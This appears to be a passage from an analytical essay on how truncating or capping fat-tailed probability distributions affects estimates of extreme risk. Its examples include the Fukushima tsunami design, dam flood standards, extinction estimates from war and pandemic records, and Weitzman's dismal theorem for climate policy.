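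The segments were defined mainly from records of the previous 400 years, in which no earthquake had broken so many of them together. A limit based on segment size therefore depended on the historical record, although it looked physical. The whole plate boundary was long enough for a magnitude 9 earthquake.

Four centuries without such an earthquake were weak evidence against one. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the annual probability is 0.75%, or about one in 133 years. If earthquakes of this size occur independently and once every 1,000 years on average, a 400-year record has a 67% chance of containing none.

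The tsunami height that the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant was designed to withstand had a similar basis. Its designers chose 3.1 metres, the height that a tsunami from Chile had reached at a nearby port in 1960. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), later recalculated the height from historical earthquakes and raised it to 5.7 metres in 2002 and 6.1 metres in 2009. In 2011 the water reached about 14 to 15 metres. It flooded the emergency generators and electrical equipment, so the plant lost its cooling and three reactors melted down.

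There had been warnings. Chronicles describe a great tsunami in the region in 869, and geologists had found the sand it left several kilometres inland on the plain around Sendai. Minoura and colleagues reported in 2001 that two older layers resembled it. They estimated that such tsunamis returned every 800 to 1,100 years, and more than 1,100 years had passed since the last. In 2008, TEPCO's engineers calculated that a large earthquake near the ocean trench off Fukushima could send 15.7 metres of water onto the site. The company sought further study and had not built defences against a wave of that height by 2011.

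Also in 2008, McCaffrey argued in *Global Frequency of Magnitude 9 Earthquakes* that nobody could yet rule out a magnitude 9 earthquake on any *subduction zone*, where one plate slides beneath another. His reason was that such earthquakes recur only after centuries, and instruments had covered only a few decades. Seismologists had long tried to explain why some subduction zones seemed unable to produce the very largest earthquakes, but the Sumatra earthquake of 2004 had already broken the supposed pattern.

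Neither warning was a forecast of what happened. McCaffrey's argument applied to every subduction zone, so it gave no special reason to worry about Tohoku. The sand layers were on the right coast, but models based on them put the earthquake of 869 at only about magnitude 8.4. Still, an engineer who took either warning seriously would have assigned some probability to earthquakes above the official maximum, and she could have used the sand layers to estimate roughly how much.

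### Design standards and impossible events

Engineers have a good answer to the charge that their limits are arbitrary. They must choose a width for a spillway and a height for a sea wall, and an unbounded distribution does not determine either. Smith told Leslie that assuming a bound was "the original sin and a brilliant engineering stroke". PMP gave dam builders a demanding standard when they had no reliable way to estimate a probability of 1 in a million.

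The results support him. The National Academies call PMP a successful standard because failures from floods beyond the design criteria have been "exceedingly rare". If all 16,000 high-hazard dams had been built for a flood with an annual probability of 1 in 10,000, and had failed in any larger flood, there would have been about 80 failures in 50 years. The rarity of failures suggests that the typical probability is lower, or that many dams survive floods larger than the ones they were designed for. This is evidence that the standard is strict, which it could be even if rainfall had no physical maximum.

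A designer who plans for a very rare flood can still ask what happens if a larger one arrives. The planned tsunami height mattered so much at Fukushima because the plant had little protection against anything higher. Watertight rooms or generators on higher ground could have kept the cooling running even if the sea wall was too low. The Onagawa nuclear plant was closer to the epicentre, but its builders had put it on ground almost 15 metres above sea level, far higher than their original tsunami estimate required. The tsunami there reached about 13 metres, and the reactors shut down safely.

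Analysts can underestimate risk when they use a design value as the upper limit of a probability distribution. Some risk studies of large American dams have capped the fitted rainfall curve at the probable maximum precipitation (PMP). If a dam can safely pass the PMP flood, the calculated probability that rain will overwhelm it is then zero, even if the true probability of exceeding the PMP is 1 in 10,000.

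## From recorded wars and pandemics to human extinction

No war or pandemic on record has come close to killing everyone, so analysts estimating the probability of extinction have to extrapolate the fitted curve beyond the data. For war, published estimates range from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 16 trillion per year. The estimates use overlapping records, and nearly all of the gap comes from how each analyst treats the tail.

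### Power laws extended to the whole population

The highest of these estimates comes from the economist Robin Hanson's *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007). Hanson takes tail exponents from published studies, including 0.41 for deaths in war, and assumes that the power law continues up to the largest possible events. He acknowledges that researchers dispute this assumption and treats it as a reference case.

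A power law gives some wars a severity S greater than the population T, so Hanson needs a rule that turns S into a number of deaths D. His simplest rule sets D to the smaller of S and T, which is capping. This gives an annual probability of extinction of about 1 in 1,000. His alternative rule is:

1/D = 1/S + 1/T

For small wars, D is almost equal to S. A war with S equal to T kills half the population, and one with S ten times as large kills 91%. The number of survivors is T²/(S + T), so for fewer than 100 of 8 billion people to survive, S must exceed about 80 million times the population. Hanson assumes humanity could recover from 100 survivors if they were close together, because groups of about 70 people seem to have settled Polynesia and the Americas. Under this rule, the annual probability of extinction is about 1 in 500,000.

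The two figures differ by a factor of 500 because they rest on different assumptions about how much people's vulnerability varies. Capping is appropriate if everyone is about equally vulnerable, and the softer rule if some people can survive far worse disasters than others because of where they live or what they have stored. We can't tell from recorded wars which rule is right, because both give almost the same D for wars of that size. Some smooth rules also lower the risk much less than this one. With the same alpha, Cirillo and Taleb's dual transformation would reduce the capped figure only about threefold.

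### Terrorist attacks

Terrorism has a lighter tail than war and many more recorded events. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) ask whether the 11 September 2001 attack on New York was too large to belong to the same distribution as other attacks. Their database lists 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007. The New York attack killed 2,749 people by their count, more than five times as many as the next deadliest.

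They removed that attack, drew thousands of random resamples from the rest, and fitted a tail to each one. They then calculated the chance of at least one attack that deadly over the whole period. A power law gave 30%, or 35% when they re-estimated the start of the tail each time. A stretched exponential, which eventually falls faster than any power law, gave 19%, and a lognormal gave 11%. They could not establish which curve fit best, but the estimates differed only by about a factor of three.

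That agreement does not extend to extinction. Clauset's exponent of 2.4 for terrorism is for the probability density, which is one higher than alpha, so alpha is 1.4. If the power law continued from 10 deaths to 8 billion, the chance that any of the 13,274 attacks would kill that many people would be about 4 in 10 billion. The other two curves eventually fall faster and would give far lower probabilities. An analyst of terrorism can therefore leave the tail untruncated and still get a negligible probability, as long as attackers use only the kinds of weapon in the record.

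The estimate also depends on the number of attacks. For 2012 to 2021, the power law gave a 12% chance of another attack as deadly as the one in New York if there were 400 deadly attacks a year, and a 94% chance if there were 10,000.

### Three in 10,000 wars

Wars between states have a much heavier tail. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) analyses 95 of them between 1823 and 2003. A power law with an alpha of 0.53 plausibly fits the 51 that caused at least 7,061 battle deaths. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, and the model implies a war as deadly as the Second World War, which caused 16.6 million battle deaths, about every 161 years.

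Extending this curve to 8 billion battle deaths gives:

P(X > 8 billion) = 51/95 × (7,061 / 8,000,000,000)^0.53 ≈ 0.00033

That is about one war in 3,000. Clauset gives an uncertainty of 0.07 for the exponent, alpha. Raising alpha by that much changes the result to one war in 8,000, and lowering it by the same amount changes it to one in 1,100.

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached nearly the same figure in his book *Only the Dead*. He estimated that a given war has a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing 8 billion people and a 1 in 200 chance of being at least twice as deadly as the Second World War.

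Stephen Clare, a researcher on the risk of great-power war, used Braumoeller's work to estimate the chance of an extinction-level war this century. He assigned a 35% probability to a future in which wars break out every two years, each with a 0.06% chance of causing extinction, and 65% to a more peaceful future in which wars break out every five years, each with a 0.03% chance. He estimated the risk at just under 1% for the century, or about 1 in 8,100 a year.

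Clare's probability of extinction comes entirely from the part of the curve above world population, so truncating the curve at 8 billion would make that probability zero. His method amounts to capping, like Hanson's first rule.

### Reasons for a bend before the limit

One critic objected that a war would be unlikely to continue once 90% of the population was dead. Clare and co-author Rani Martin later looked for evidence on how the tail behaves. They found seven studies that had fitted a power law to battle deaths, with alphas between 0.35 and 0.74. Only two had tried other curves, and in both, other curves fitted well too.

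Clare and Martin also looked for mechanisms that might limit how large a war can grow. Cioffi-Revilla and Midlarsky had suggested in 2004 that public pressure for peace grows as more of the population is drawn in, and that enormous wars may become too complicated to manage. Clare and Martin found neither mechanism fully convincing. They thought that 19th-century technology had probably kept wars far too small to cause human extinction, but that nuclear, biological and autonomous weapons had weakened this limit.

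Year-to-year changes in fighting provide more direct evidence. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, divide each year's battle deaths in a conflict by the previous year's, using data from 1946 to 2008. Across 188 civil wars, a tenfold or even hundredfold rise was about as common as a fall of the same size. But the very largest civil wars tended to become less intense. Clauset and colleagues found no such tendency in wars between states, where they describe a persistent risk of escalation.

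This is a reason to taper a curve fitted to civil wars, but not one fitted to interstate wars. However, the interstate data consist of only 97 year-to-year changes in 18 conflicts, all far smaller than the Second World War, so they could hardly reveal a limit that takes effect at hundreds of millions of deaths.

### One hundred and eleven curves

Vasco Grilo, who writes on extinction risk, thought Clare's estimate was far too high. He argued that power laws often overstate the risk of extreme events because real tails usually start to fall faster at some point. He cited David Roodman's analysis of solar storms, in which replacing a power law with a GPD lowered the estimated risk of a storm as severe as the 1859 Carrington Event, the most intense on record, by about two orders of magnitude. Because a storm of that size has happened, the two curves can be checked at least roughly against history,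 which isn't possible for an extinction-level war.

In 2023 Grilo estimated the annual probability that war kills everyone. He took combatant deaths in each year from 1816 to 2014 as a share of world population, kept the worst 10% of years, and fitted all 111 types of distribution in a standard software library to the logarithms of those shares. He assumed that combatants make up half of all war deaths. His preferred estimate, the median of the 100 best fits, was 6.36 × 10^−14, or about 1 in 16 trillion.

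The Pareto fit gave an annual probability of 1 in 8,200, almost the same as Clare's estimate. The GPD gave exactly zero, because the fitted distribution had an upper limit below 100% of the population. Grilo pointed out that extreme value theory favours the GPD for tails, but acknowledged in a footnote that the theory concerns the deaths themselves, and that their logarithms need not follow a GPD.

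Grilo (2024) repeated the exercise in *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* with a longer record, a catalogue of conflicts from 1400 to 2000 that includes civilian deaths. This time the GPD gave the high estimate and the Pareto the low one.

| Annual probability of extinction | Combatant deaths, 1816–2014 | All conflict deaths, 1400–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto | 1 in 8,200 | 0 |
| GPD | 0 | 1 in 2,900 |
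| Median across fits | 1 in 16 trillion | 0 |

The two families changed places, so neither is reliably the more cautious choice. The earlier data set covers 199 years, so its worst 10% is about 20 years, which the fitting procedure sorted into a histogram of only four or five bars. Many curves can match so few bars. Of the 111 curves, 102 scored at least 99.7% on R², the usual measure of fit, yet their annual probabilities of extinction ranged from zero to more than 1%. Clauset, who commented on a draft, gave the overall verdict that "these calculations are fun, but they are not science", and warned that a high R² does not show that a heavy-tailed curve fits well.

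### Keeping only the worst years

Because the 111 fits disagreed so much, Grilo put more weight on a simpler method for the longer record. He fitted a Pareto tail to only the worst years and steadily raised the starting point.

| Years included | Annual probability of extinction |
|---|---|
| Worst 287 | about 1 in 8,000 |
| Worst 132 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Worst 33 | 1 in 5.8 billion |
| Worst 32 | 1 in 111 billion |

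The implied alpha rises from about 1 in the first row to about 4 in the last. Grilo concludes that the risk is astronomically low, since the worst years are the most relevant to extinction and he thought 32 was a large enough sample. But dropping a single year lowers the estimate 19-fold between the last two rows, which suggests the sample is too small.

The 32 years may also reflect little more than one war. The deadliest years in the adjusted data fall in the first half of the 17th century, mostly because of the Thirty Years' War, which spanned 31 calendar years. Dividing a long war into years puts many similar values near the top of the list, which makes the tail look steep.

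The height of that run is uncertain too. To correct for missing records, Grilo assumed that the catalogue includes 4% of conflict deaths in 1400, 10% in 1700 and 100% in 2000. He based the correction on estimates by Peter Brecke, who compiled the catalogue and warned that they were little better than wild guesses. The correction multiplies the deaths recorded for 1630 by about 12. Without it, the worst years are those of the two world wars.

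Clare's related objection to using annual deaths was that the years of a single war are not independent draws. Grilo replied that a war could kill 8 billion people over a century without causing extinction, because births would replace them. World population grew during both world wars. Grilo also noted that his Pareto fit to annual deaths agreed with Clare's figure, which came from deaths per war. So the choice between annual deaths and deaths per war does not explain their disagreement when both use a Pareto curve, but it matters much more when the estimate depends on a few dozen of the worst years.

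### Median or mean

For the first data set, the 100 best fits have a median of 1 in 16 trillion but a mean of about 1 in 760. Using the mean instead of the median therefore raises the estimate by a factor of about 20 billion, more than any other choice in the dispute.

A critic argued for using the mean, because if ten curves are equally plausible and the data cannot separate them, each has a 10% chance of being right and the overall probability is their average. The same reasoning supports averaging over candidate cut-offs. Grilo answered that the mean lets a single high estimate override many low ones. The mean of his 33 best fits was about 1 in 9 trillion, and adding the 34th raised it to 1 in 155,000. He thought the 34th curve should get very little weight and noted that medians had outperformed means on a forecasting platform.

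The critic is right about the arithmetic, since the curves are rival hypotheses. Grilo can still reject the simple mean by giving the curves unequal weights. But the Pareto fit alone implies an annual probability of 1 in 8,200, so for the total to be as low as 1 in 16 trillion, he would have to give that curve less than one chance in 1.9 billion of being right. A good record for medians on ordinary forecasting questions does not justify that much confidence about the tail of war deaths.

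Grilo had a better argument against the Pareto curve itself. Every fit of his that gave an annual extinction risk as high as Clare's also gave at least a 14.8% chance that a war killing 10% of humanity in a year would go on to kill everyone. (A Pareto tail with an alpha of 0.83 gives this chance for any tenfold increase in size.) Grilo thought this was far too high. Clare thought it was high but not ludicrous, and accepted that his own estimate might be about ten times too large. Dividing his estimate by ten gives roughly 1 in 80,000 a year, still about 200 million times Grilo's figure.

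### New weapons and very small numbers

Clare also doubted that wars since 1816 all come from one distribution. He argued that the Second World War was so large partly because of globalisation and new weapons, and that the distribution has probably shifted again since. Grilo replied that the area nuclear weapons could destroy in a first strike has fallen 89% since its 1962 peak. Deaths in conflict, as a share of population, show no clear upward trend over six centuries, although weapons improved throughout. More destructive weapons may also deter wars.

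These replies bear on whether the danger has grown since 1962. They give much less reason to treat older wars as a guide to it, because nuclear weapons existed in only 56 of the 601 years in the longer record. Deterrence could also make large wars rarer while making the worst of them much larger.

Another critic objected that nobody would use asteroid deaths from the last 200 years to estimate the chance of an impact that kills a billion people, because astronomers have better evidence about the asteroids themselves. Grilo answered that the extrapolation is much longer for asteroids. The worst year for war in his first data set killed about 0.3% of humanity, so extinction would kill about 300 times as many people. For asteroids, he put the factor at 10 million or more. The war estimate is therefore less fragile than the asteroid one, but a factor of 300 is still a long extrapolation when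 curves that fit the data equally well disagree so much beyond it.

Clare's last objection was to how low the estimate was. At one extinction every 16 trillion years, the average wait would be more than a thousand times the age of the universe. Raising a prior probability that low to 1 in 10,000 would take evidence about 1.6 billion times as likely to appear if a war that caused extinction were coming as if it were not. Grilo said that the figure was only a starting point based on war deaths and could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude. He also argued that people judge tiny probabilities badly and tend to guess numbers above 1% for anything they do not understand. His separate estimate for nuclear war, based on its likely effects, was about 1 in 1.8 billion a year, nearly 9,000 times his figure for all wars.

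The record alone cannot support a probability as low as 1 in 16 trillion. With 601 years and no extinction, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 200 a year, and using 200,000 years lowers it only to about 1 in 67,000. Any lower estimate depends on the shape of the fitted curve.

### A human as tall as the distance to the Sun

Grilo defended the use of the curve with a thought experiment. The probability that someone born in 2024 will grow taller than the distance from the Earth to the Sun is obviously far below one in a million. Grilo attributed this to the distribution of heights, which is roughly normal and gives almost no probability to enormous ones. An estimate based on the number of years without such a person could not be much below one in a million, because humans have existed for about a million years.

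A critic accepted the probability but gave different reasons for it. Muscles could not support such a body, because weight grows with the cube of height and strength only with the square. There would not be enough food, and the head would be outside the atmosphere. Someone who grew two feet a year for 120 years would still reach only 240 feet. These facts would settle the question even without a table of heights, whereas someone who had only the table and an assurance that it looked normally distributed should be much less sure about extreme values.

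The heights of real people support the critic. Suppose that men average 172 centimetres with a standard deviation of 8. A normal curve then gives a man a chance of about one in a billion billion of reaching 242 centimetres, so nobody should ever have been that tall. At least 33 people have. Grilo replied that he would not have made this mistake, because his method fits the largest observations rather than the middle of the distribution. This is a fair defence of fitting the tail separately, but the reason nobody can be a kilometre tall is biological, and the tail of recorded heights would not explain it.

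Clauset uses heights to show how strange a power law is. If American heights followed one, with the real average of about 1.7 metres, one person would be as tall as the Empire State Building and 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall. Battle deaths do look like this over the recorded range, and no one can explain what limits a war as well as biologists can explain what limits human height. Scattered populations and collapsing supply lines would probably make the last survivors hard to kill, as in Hanson's softer rule. That supports a lower probability for extinction than for a war that kills half of humanity, but it does not justify a probability as low as 1 in 16 trillion.

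### Dragon kings

Many of the tallest people had disorders that made their bodies produce too much growth hormone. Ordinary variation in height has other causes, so a curve fitted to it underestimates how many extremely tall people there are. The physicist Didier Sornette introduced the term *dragon king* for an event that is larger than the fitted tail predicts because a different process produces it. In such cases, truncation makes the estimate worse, since it removes probability from a region where the fitted curve already has too little.

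It is hard to identify a dragon king from its size, because an ordinary heavy tail can also produce events that seem to need a special explanation. With a Pareto tail, the chance that the largest event is more than r times the second largest is r^−alpha. For terrorism, with an alpha of 1.4, the deadliest attack has about a 9% chance of being at least 5.5 times as deadly as the next. Clauset and Woodard estimate an 11% to 35% chance of at least one attack as deadly as the New York attack in the period they studied, and conclude that it was not an outlier.

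The data contain no evidence of a dragon king that has not yet happened. A nuclear war between great powers could be one, because it could kill people through fires, fallout and famine faster than any recorded war. The argument that it would be one has to come from knowledge of the weapons.

Grilo writes that the unobserved part of the tail might be flatter than the fitted curve, but it might also be steeper, so a Pareto curve remains a good starting point. However, the two errors do not cancel. Suppose that the fitted alpha is 1, and that the true value beyond the record is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. Under the fitted curve, an event that breaks the record has a 1% chance of being at least 100 times as large as the old record. The chance is 10% with the flatter tail and 0.1% with the steeper one, for an average of about 5%, five times the fitted curve's estimate.

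### Pandemics

Grilo used the same method for pandemics as for conflicts but reached the opposite conclusion. In 2021, Marani and colleagues published a list of historical epidemics, with dates and death tolls, and fitted a GPD with a power-law tail to it. Grilo took the epidemics since 1500, added COVID-19, and spread the deaths in each epidemic evenly over its duration. He then fitted Pareto tails to smaller and smaller sets of the worst years.

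| Share of humanity killed in the mildest year included | Annual probability of extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.202% | 1 in 4,900 |
| 1.31% | 1 in 1,200 |
| 7.30% (worst six years) | 1 in 1 million |
| 7.39% (worst three years) | 1 in 93,000 |
| 10.1% (worst two years) | 1 in 7 × 10^33 |

The estimate falls, rises, falls, rises and falls again. Grilo dismissed the last row because it depends on two years, and concluded that a pandemic might be able to cause extinction.

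The six worst years come from two groups of epidemics, mainly in the Americas, in 1519–1520 and 1545–1548. The four years of the second group all have values between 7.30% and 7.39% because Grilo spread the deaths evenly across them. The jumps in the lower rows partly reflect whether the fit includes all four of those years or only one. His correction for missing records, which he borrowed from the conflict data, multiplies the deaths recorded for 1520 by about 16. Without it, that year's deaths would be about 0.7% of humanity instead of 10.3%.

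Humanity's long survival is evidence against the estimates in the first two rows. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues put the rate of extinction from all natural causes below 1 in 87,000 a year, and these estimates for pandemics alone are 18 and 72 times higher. They could be right only if natural pandemics had become far more dangerous in modern conditions. The epidemics of the 16th century suggest the opposite, because they struck people who had never been exposed to diseases common in Europe, and no population of that size is so isolated now. Grilo guessed that the risk from natural pandemics, excluding engineered diseases, was below 1 in 10 billion a year, much lower than his fits gave.

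Another analyst, who had processed Marani and colleagues' data differently, told Grilo that a truncated power law fitted well and gave much lower probabilities for extreme pandemics. Without a cut-off, the curve predicted more pandemics as severe as the 1918 influenza and COVID-19 than had occurred. That shortage is weak evidence for a cut-off, because it depends on a handful of events. If the curve without a cut-off predicted five such pandemics and two had occurred, chance alone would produce a shortage at least that large about 12% of the time.

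Both pandemics' positions on the plot are also uncertain because estimates of their death tolls differ severalfold. COVID-19 was not in the original list, so each analyst has to choose a figure for it. If the epidemics of the 16th century were nearly as deadly as Grilo's correction implies, neither the 1918 pandemic nor COVID-19 belongs at the top. An analyst who started her list in 1600 and truncated the fitted distribution at the worst year since would then give zero probability to an epidemic as deadly as the one in 1520.

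## When a decision depends on the cut-off

A cost-benefit analysis weights the harm from each possible outcome by its probability. Truncating the distribution therefore removes the benefit of preventing any outcome beyond the cut-off. For most decisions this hardly matters, because those outcomes are too improbable to affect the total. Weitzman (2008) argues in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that climate policy is an exception. He calls his main result the *dismal theorem*.

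### The dismal theorem

Weitzman compares consumption today, which he sets at 1, with consumption about two centuries from now, C, after subtracting all damage from climate change. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to a poor society than to a rich one, and economists often represent this with a power law:

value of one extra unit = C^(−eta)

Eta measures *relative risk aversion*. Weitzman suggests a value of 2, and *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck 2010) gives a usual range of 1.5 to 4. With eta at 2, an extra unit of consumption is worth 100 times as much as today if consumption falls to a tenth of its present level, and 10,000 times as much if it falls to a hundredth. Averaging this value over all possible levels of C, and discounting for the delay, gives the amount of present consumption worth giving up for one sure unit in the future.

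If the logarithm of C has a normal distribution with a known mean mu and a known standard deviation s, the average is finite:

average value = exp(−eta × mu + eta² × s² / 2)

In practice nobody knows s. The analyst has to estimate it from n observations, which Weitzman pictures as the results of n scientific studies. A finite sample is compatible with many values of s, including some large ones. She therefore averages the normal distributions for all of them, giving more weight to the values that the data support. The result is a Student-t distribution, which looks almost normal in the middle but has a Pareto tail. (The effect is not special to the normal distribution. Weitzman (2012), in *A Precautionary Tale of Uncertain Tail Fattening*, finds that averaging over an uncertain rate of decline makes a tail relatively fatter the further out one looks.)

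Far out in this tail, the probability density falls in proportion to the logarithm of the loss raised to the power −(n + k), where k measures the strength of the analyst's prior knowledge. If n + k is 10, each doubling of the logarithm divides the density by about 1,000. A fall in consumption from 1% of today's level to 0.01% doubles the logarithm and makes an extra unit of consumption 10,000 times as valuable. The next doubling takes consumption to a hundred-millionth of today's level and multiplies that value by another 100 million, while the density again falls only about 1,000-fold. Because the value keeps growing faster than the density falls, the average value of an extra unit is infinite.

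More data would make the tail steeper, but no finite amount would make the expected value of an extra unit of consumption finite. A Pareto tail for war deaths has a finite mean if alpha is above 1. Here the Pareto tail applies to the logarithm of consumption, and the value of an extra unit grows exponentially as that logarithm falls, so no alpha is high enough.

### A floor under consumption

Weitzman does not take the infinity literally. He removes it by capping rather than truncating, setting a minimum level of consumption, D, to represent death or the end of civilisation and treating every worse outcome as if consumption were exactly D.

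He derives D from the value people place on survival. Economists estimate the *value of a statistical life* from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. If lambda is that value as a multiple of annual consumption, and eta is 2, the floor is:

D = 1 / (1 + lambda)

Weitzman takes 100 as a rough value of lambda for an individual life, which puts the floor at about 1% of today's consumption. He thinks the survival of civilisation is worth much more, and a lambda of 1,000 puts the floor at about 0.1%. An extra unit of consumption is worth about 10,000 times as much at the 1% floor as it is today, and about a million times as much at the 0.1% floor. A 0.1% chance of falling to the floor therefore adds about 10 times today's value to the average value of an extra unit if the floor is 1%, and about 1,000 times if it is 0.1%.

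The choice also determines how much a society should pay to prevent a catastrophe. In one of Weitzman's examples, a catastrophe that would end all life has a probability of 0.5%, lambda is 1,000 and eta is 2. Ignoring discounting, society should be willing to give up 83% of its consumption to remove the risk. His utility function gives a simple formula for other cases with the same eta, where p is the probability of the catastrophe:

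share of consumption = p × lambda / (1 + p × lambda)

| Treatment of a catastrophe with a probability of 0.5% | Share of consumption worth paying |
|---|---|
| Truncated away | 0 |
| Lambda of 100 | 33% |
| Lambda of 1,000 | 83% |
| Lambda of 10,000 | 98% |

Weitzman accepts that truncating the distribution, limiting utility or ruling out large values of s would also make the answer finite. But he objects that the answer then depends on "artificial constraints or parameters that we really do not understand". He makes an exception when strong prior knowledge limits the damage, for example if a risk threatens only a small part of someone's wealth.

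Weitzman proves that for any fixed amount of data, the estimate grows without limit as lambda rises. But for any fixed lambda, the estimate approaches the correct value as data accumulate, and the floor eventually stops mattering if the true probability of reaching it is low enough. The theorem doesn't establish whether the estimate is already sensitive at a realistic lambda, which has to be worked out case by case.

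### Limits on warming

The most uncertain quantity in climate science is *climate sensitivity*, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. Weitzman averages the upper estimates from 22 studies cited in 2007 by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, and gets a 5% chance that sensitivity exceeds 7 °C. He puts the chance that it exceeds 10 °C at about 1%. After allowing for greenhouse gases that warming could release from permafrost and other natural stores, he assumes a 5% chance of more than 10 °C of warming and a 1% chance of more than 20 °C. He calls these figures "wildly-uncertain" guesses.

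One of Weitzman's sources, an IPCC comparison of studies, had already been truncated to give every study zero probability above 10 °C. For three of the studies, this conflicted with figures elsewhere in the IPCC report, and he used those figures instead.

In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) objects to the averaging because it gives a study with 10 observations as much weight as one with 10,000. He also proposes an upper limit based on an ice core from Vostok in Antarctica, which records temperature and carbon dioxide over 400,000 years. Because warming also releases carbon dioxide, regressing temperature on carbon dioxide overstates how much warming the gas causes, so Nordhaus treats the estimate as an upper bound. It is about 13 °C per doubling of carbon dioxide at Vostok, or 10.8 °C after he adjusts for the stronger warming near the poles. He suggests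 truncating the distribution at around 12 °C and cites *Bounded Uncertainty and Climate Change Economics*, a 2010 paper by Costello and three colleagues, as a rigorous proof that a finite limit removes the infinite result.

This is a much better reason for a cut-off than the absence of a larger event, because Nordhaus can explain why his estimate should be too high. But he assumes that one straight-line relationship holds even at temperatures far above any in the core. Weitzman also anticipates this point. He argues that even if physics limits warming, nobody knows how much harm the highest possible temperatures would do, so the loss of welfare is still unbounded for practical purposes.

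Newbold and Daigneault (2008), in *Climate Response Uncertainty and the Expected Benefits of Greenhouse Gas Emissions Reductions*, calculate how much present consumption is worth giving up for one sure unit in 100 years. If warming is certain to be 3 °C, the answer is 0.01956 units. They then try two fat-tailed distributions of warming, each with a median of 3 °C and a 5% chance of more than 10 °C. With a cut-off at 10,000 °C, the answers are 8 × 10^40 and 5 × 10^64. With a cut-off at 50 °C, they are 0.01964 and 0.01968, almost the same as with no uncertainty. Raising the answer by more than 20% requires a cut-off of nearly 450 °C for one distribution and nearly 3,000 °C for the other.

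The astronomical values in this calculation come entirely from impossible temperatures, so an analyst could cut those temperatures off without worrying about exactly where. However, the calculation assumes very mild damage. Warming of 3 °C lowers consumption by 2.5%, and at the same rate 50 °C lowers it by only 34%. Few economists would defend that figure, since Earth's average surface temperature would be about 65 °C.

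Newbold and Daigneault get a very different result from a second model, in which 10 °C of warming halves consumption and a floor limits the loss. Accounting for uncertainty then raises the amount worth paying to eliminate climate damage nearly 15-fold or 20-fold, depending on the shape of the damage curve. These figures come from averaging the published studies' distributions, which treats the studies as rival models of the same data. When Newbold and Daigneault instead treat the studies as independent evidence and multiply the distributions, the increase almost disappears. They think the right method lies between the two, but that most climate scientists would favour one closer to averaging.

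Later research has not removed the asymmetry. In its 2021 report, the IPCC still had less confidence in the upper end (5 °C) of its very likely range for climate sensitivity than in the lower end.

### Limits on harm

Pindyck puts the limit on harm instead of temperature. He finds it reasonable that an extra unit of consumption becomes very valuable as consumption approaches zero, but not that its value becomes infinite. If that value has a maximum, its average is finite even with a fat tail.

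Pindyck compares an exponential distribution of warming with a Pareto distribution with an alpha of 4/3. Both give about a 10% chance of more than 4.5 °C. The chance of more than 20 °C is 1.7% with the Pareto distribution and less than 1 in 20,000 with the exponential. He sets consumption at 1/(1 + T) for a warming of T degrees, so 10 °C destroys 91% of it, far more than in most climate models. He then assumes that the value of an extra unit of consumption stops rising above some cut-off temperature. The table gives the average value for several cut-offs, calculated from his formulas with eta at 2 and today's value at 1.

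| Warming at which the value stops rising | Consumption at that point | Average value, exponential tail | Average value, Pareto tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | 17% | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10 °C | 9% | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 20 °C | 5% | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| 100 °C | 1% | 13.0 | 63 |
| 1,000 °C | 0.1% | 13.0 | 298 |
| never | 0 | 13.0 | infinite |

If the value stops rising at any temperature below about 10 °C, the thin tail justifies more spending than the fat one, because it assigns a higher probability to moderate warming. Pindyck concludes that the thickness of the tail does not by itself determine how strict a policy should be.

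The lower rows support Weitzman's view. The limits of 100 °C and 1,000 °C are physically absurd, but in Pindyck's model consumption falls to Weitzman's two floors at those temperatures. With those floors, the fat tail gives an average value about 5 or 23 times as high as the thin tail does. Pindyck's result depends on harm reaching its maximum while about a tenth of consumption remains.

A limit on warming has a different effect from a limit on harm. If warming could not exceed 12 °C, truncating Pindyck's Pareto distribution there would give an average of 9.4, and lowering the floor further would not change that average.

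Nordhaus tries to measure the tail of economic losses directly, using declines in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. If the size of the collapse (the factor by which consumption shrinks) has a Pareto tail with exponent alpha, the average value of an extra unit of consumption is infinite when risk aversion, eta, is at least alpha. He estimates alpha at between 3.7 and 4.5 for declines of more than about 15%, and at 2.36 for declines of more than 70%. He concludes that the tail is too thin for the dismal theorem to apply at normal risk aversion.

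Nordhaus makes the margin look wider than it is. He says that eta would have to exceed alpha by one for the average to be infinite, but that condition applies to the exponent of the probability density near zero consumption, and he estimated the exponent of the exceedance probability. An eta of 2 gives a finite average with all his estimates, but an eta of 3, which is within Pindyck's range, gives an infinite average with his lowest estimate. The data for the worst declines come largely from Liberia. A collapsing country can import food and receive aid from the rest of the world, so national disasters may be a poor guide to a global one.

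### Whether policy can change the tail

A government cannot choose a policy from an infinite expected loss alone. Nordhaus points out that Weitzman's basic model contains no policies, so it cannot show that any policy would help. If an asteroid could destroy the Earth and nobody could deflect it, the fat tail of asteroid damage would be irrelevant to every decision.

Nordhaus suggests a test for whether a tail matters, using the example of the distance that a building code requires between houses and a fault. An engineer first ignores all earthquakes with an annual probability below 1% and gets a distance of 100 metres. She then repeats the analysis with cut-offs of 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. If the distance hardly changes, she can ignore the tail. If it increases but then settles, the tail matters, and she needs to include enough of it to reach the point where the distance settles. If the distance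 goes to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, and never settles, there is no best distance. Nordhaus calls this last case strong tail dominance and finds no convincing evidence of it in climate change.

Emissions cuts probably do thin the tail of climate damage, as the philosopher Corey Dethier argues in *Methodologies of Uncertainty*, since less carbon dioxide makes it less likely that warming will set off large releases of methane. He describes a condition that the economist Antony Millner derived in 2013 for when a policy thins the tail enough. Suppose that under the policy the probability density of warming falls as T to the power of −f, and that damage rises as T to the power of gamma. The benefit of further cuts is finite only if:

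f > 1 + gamma × (eta − 1)

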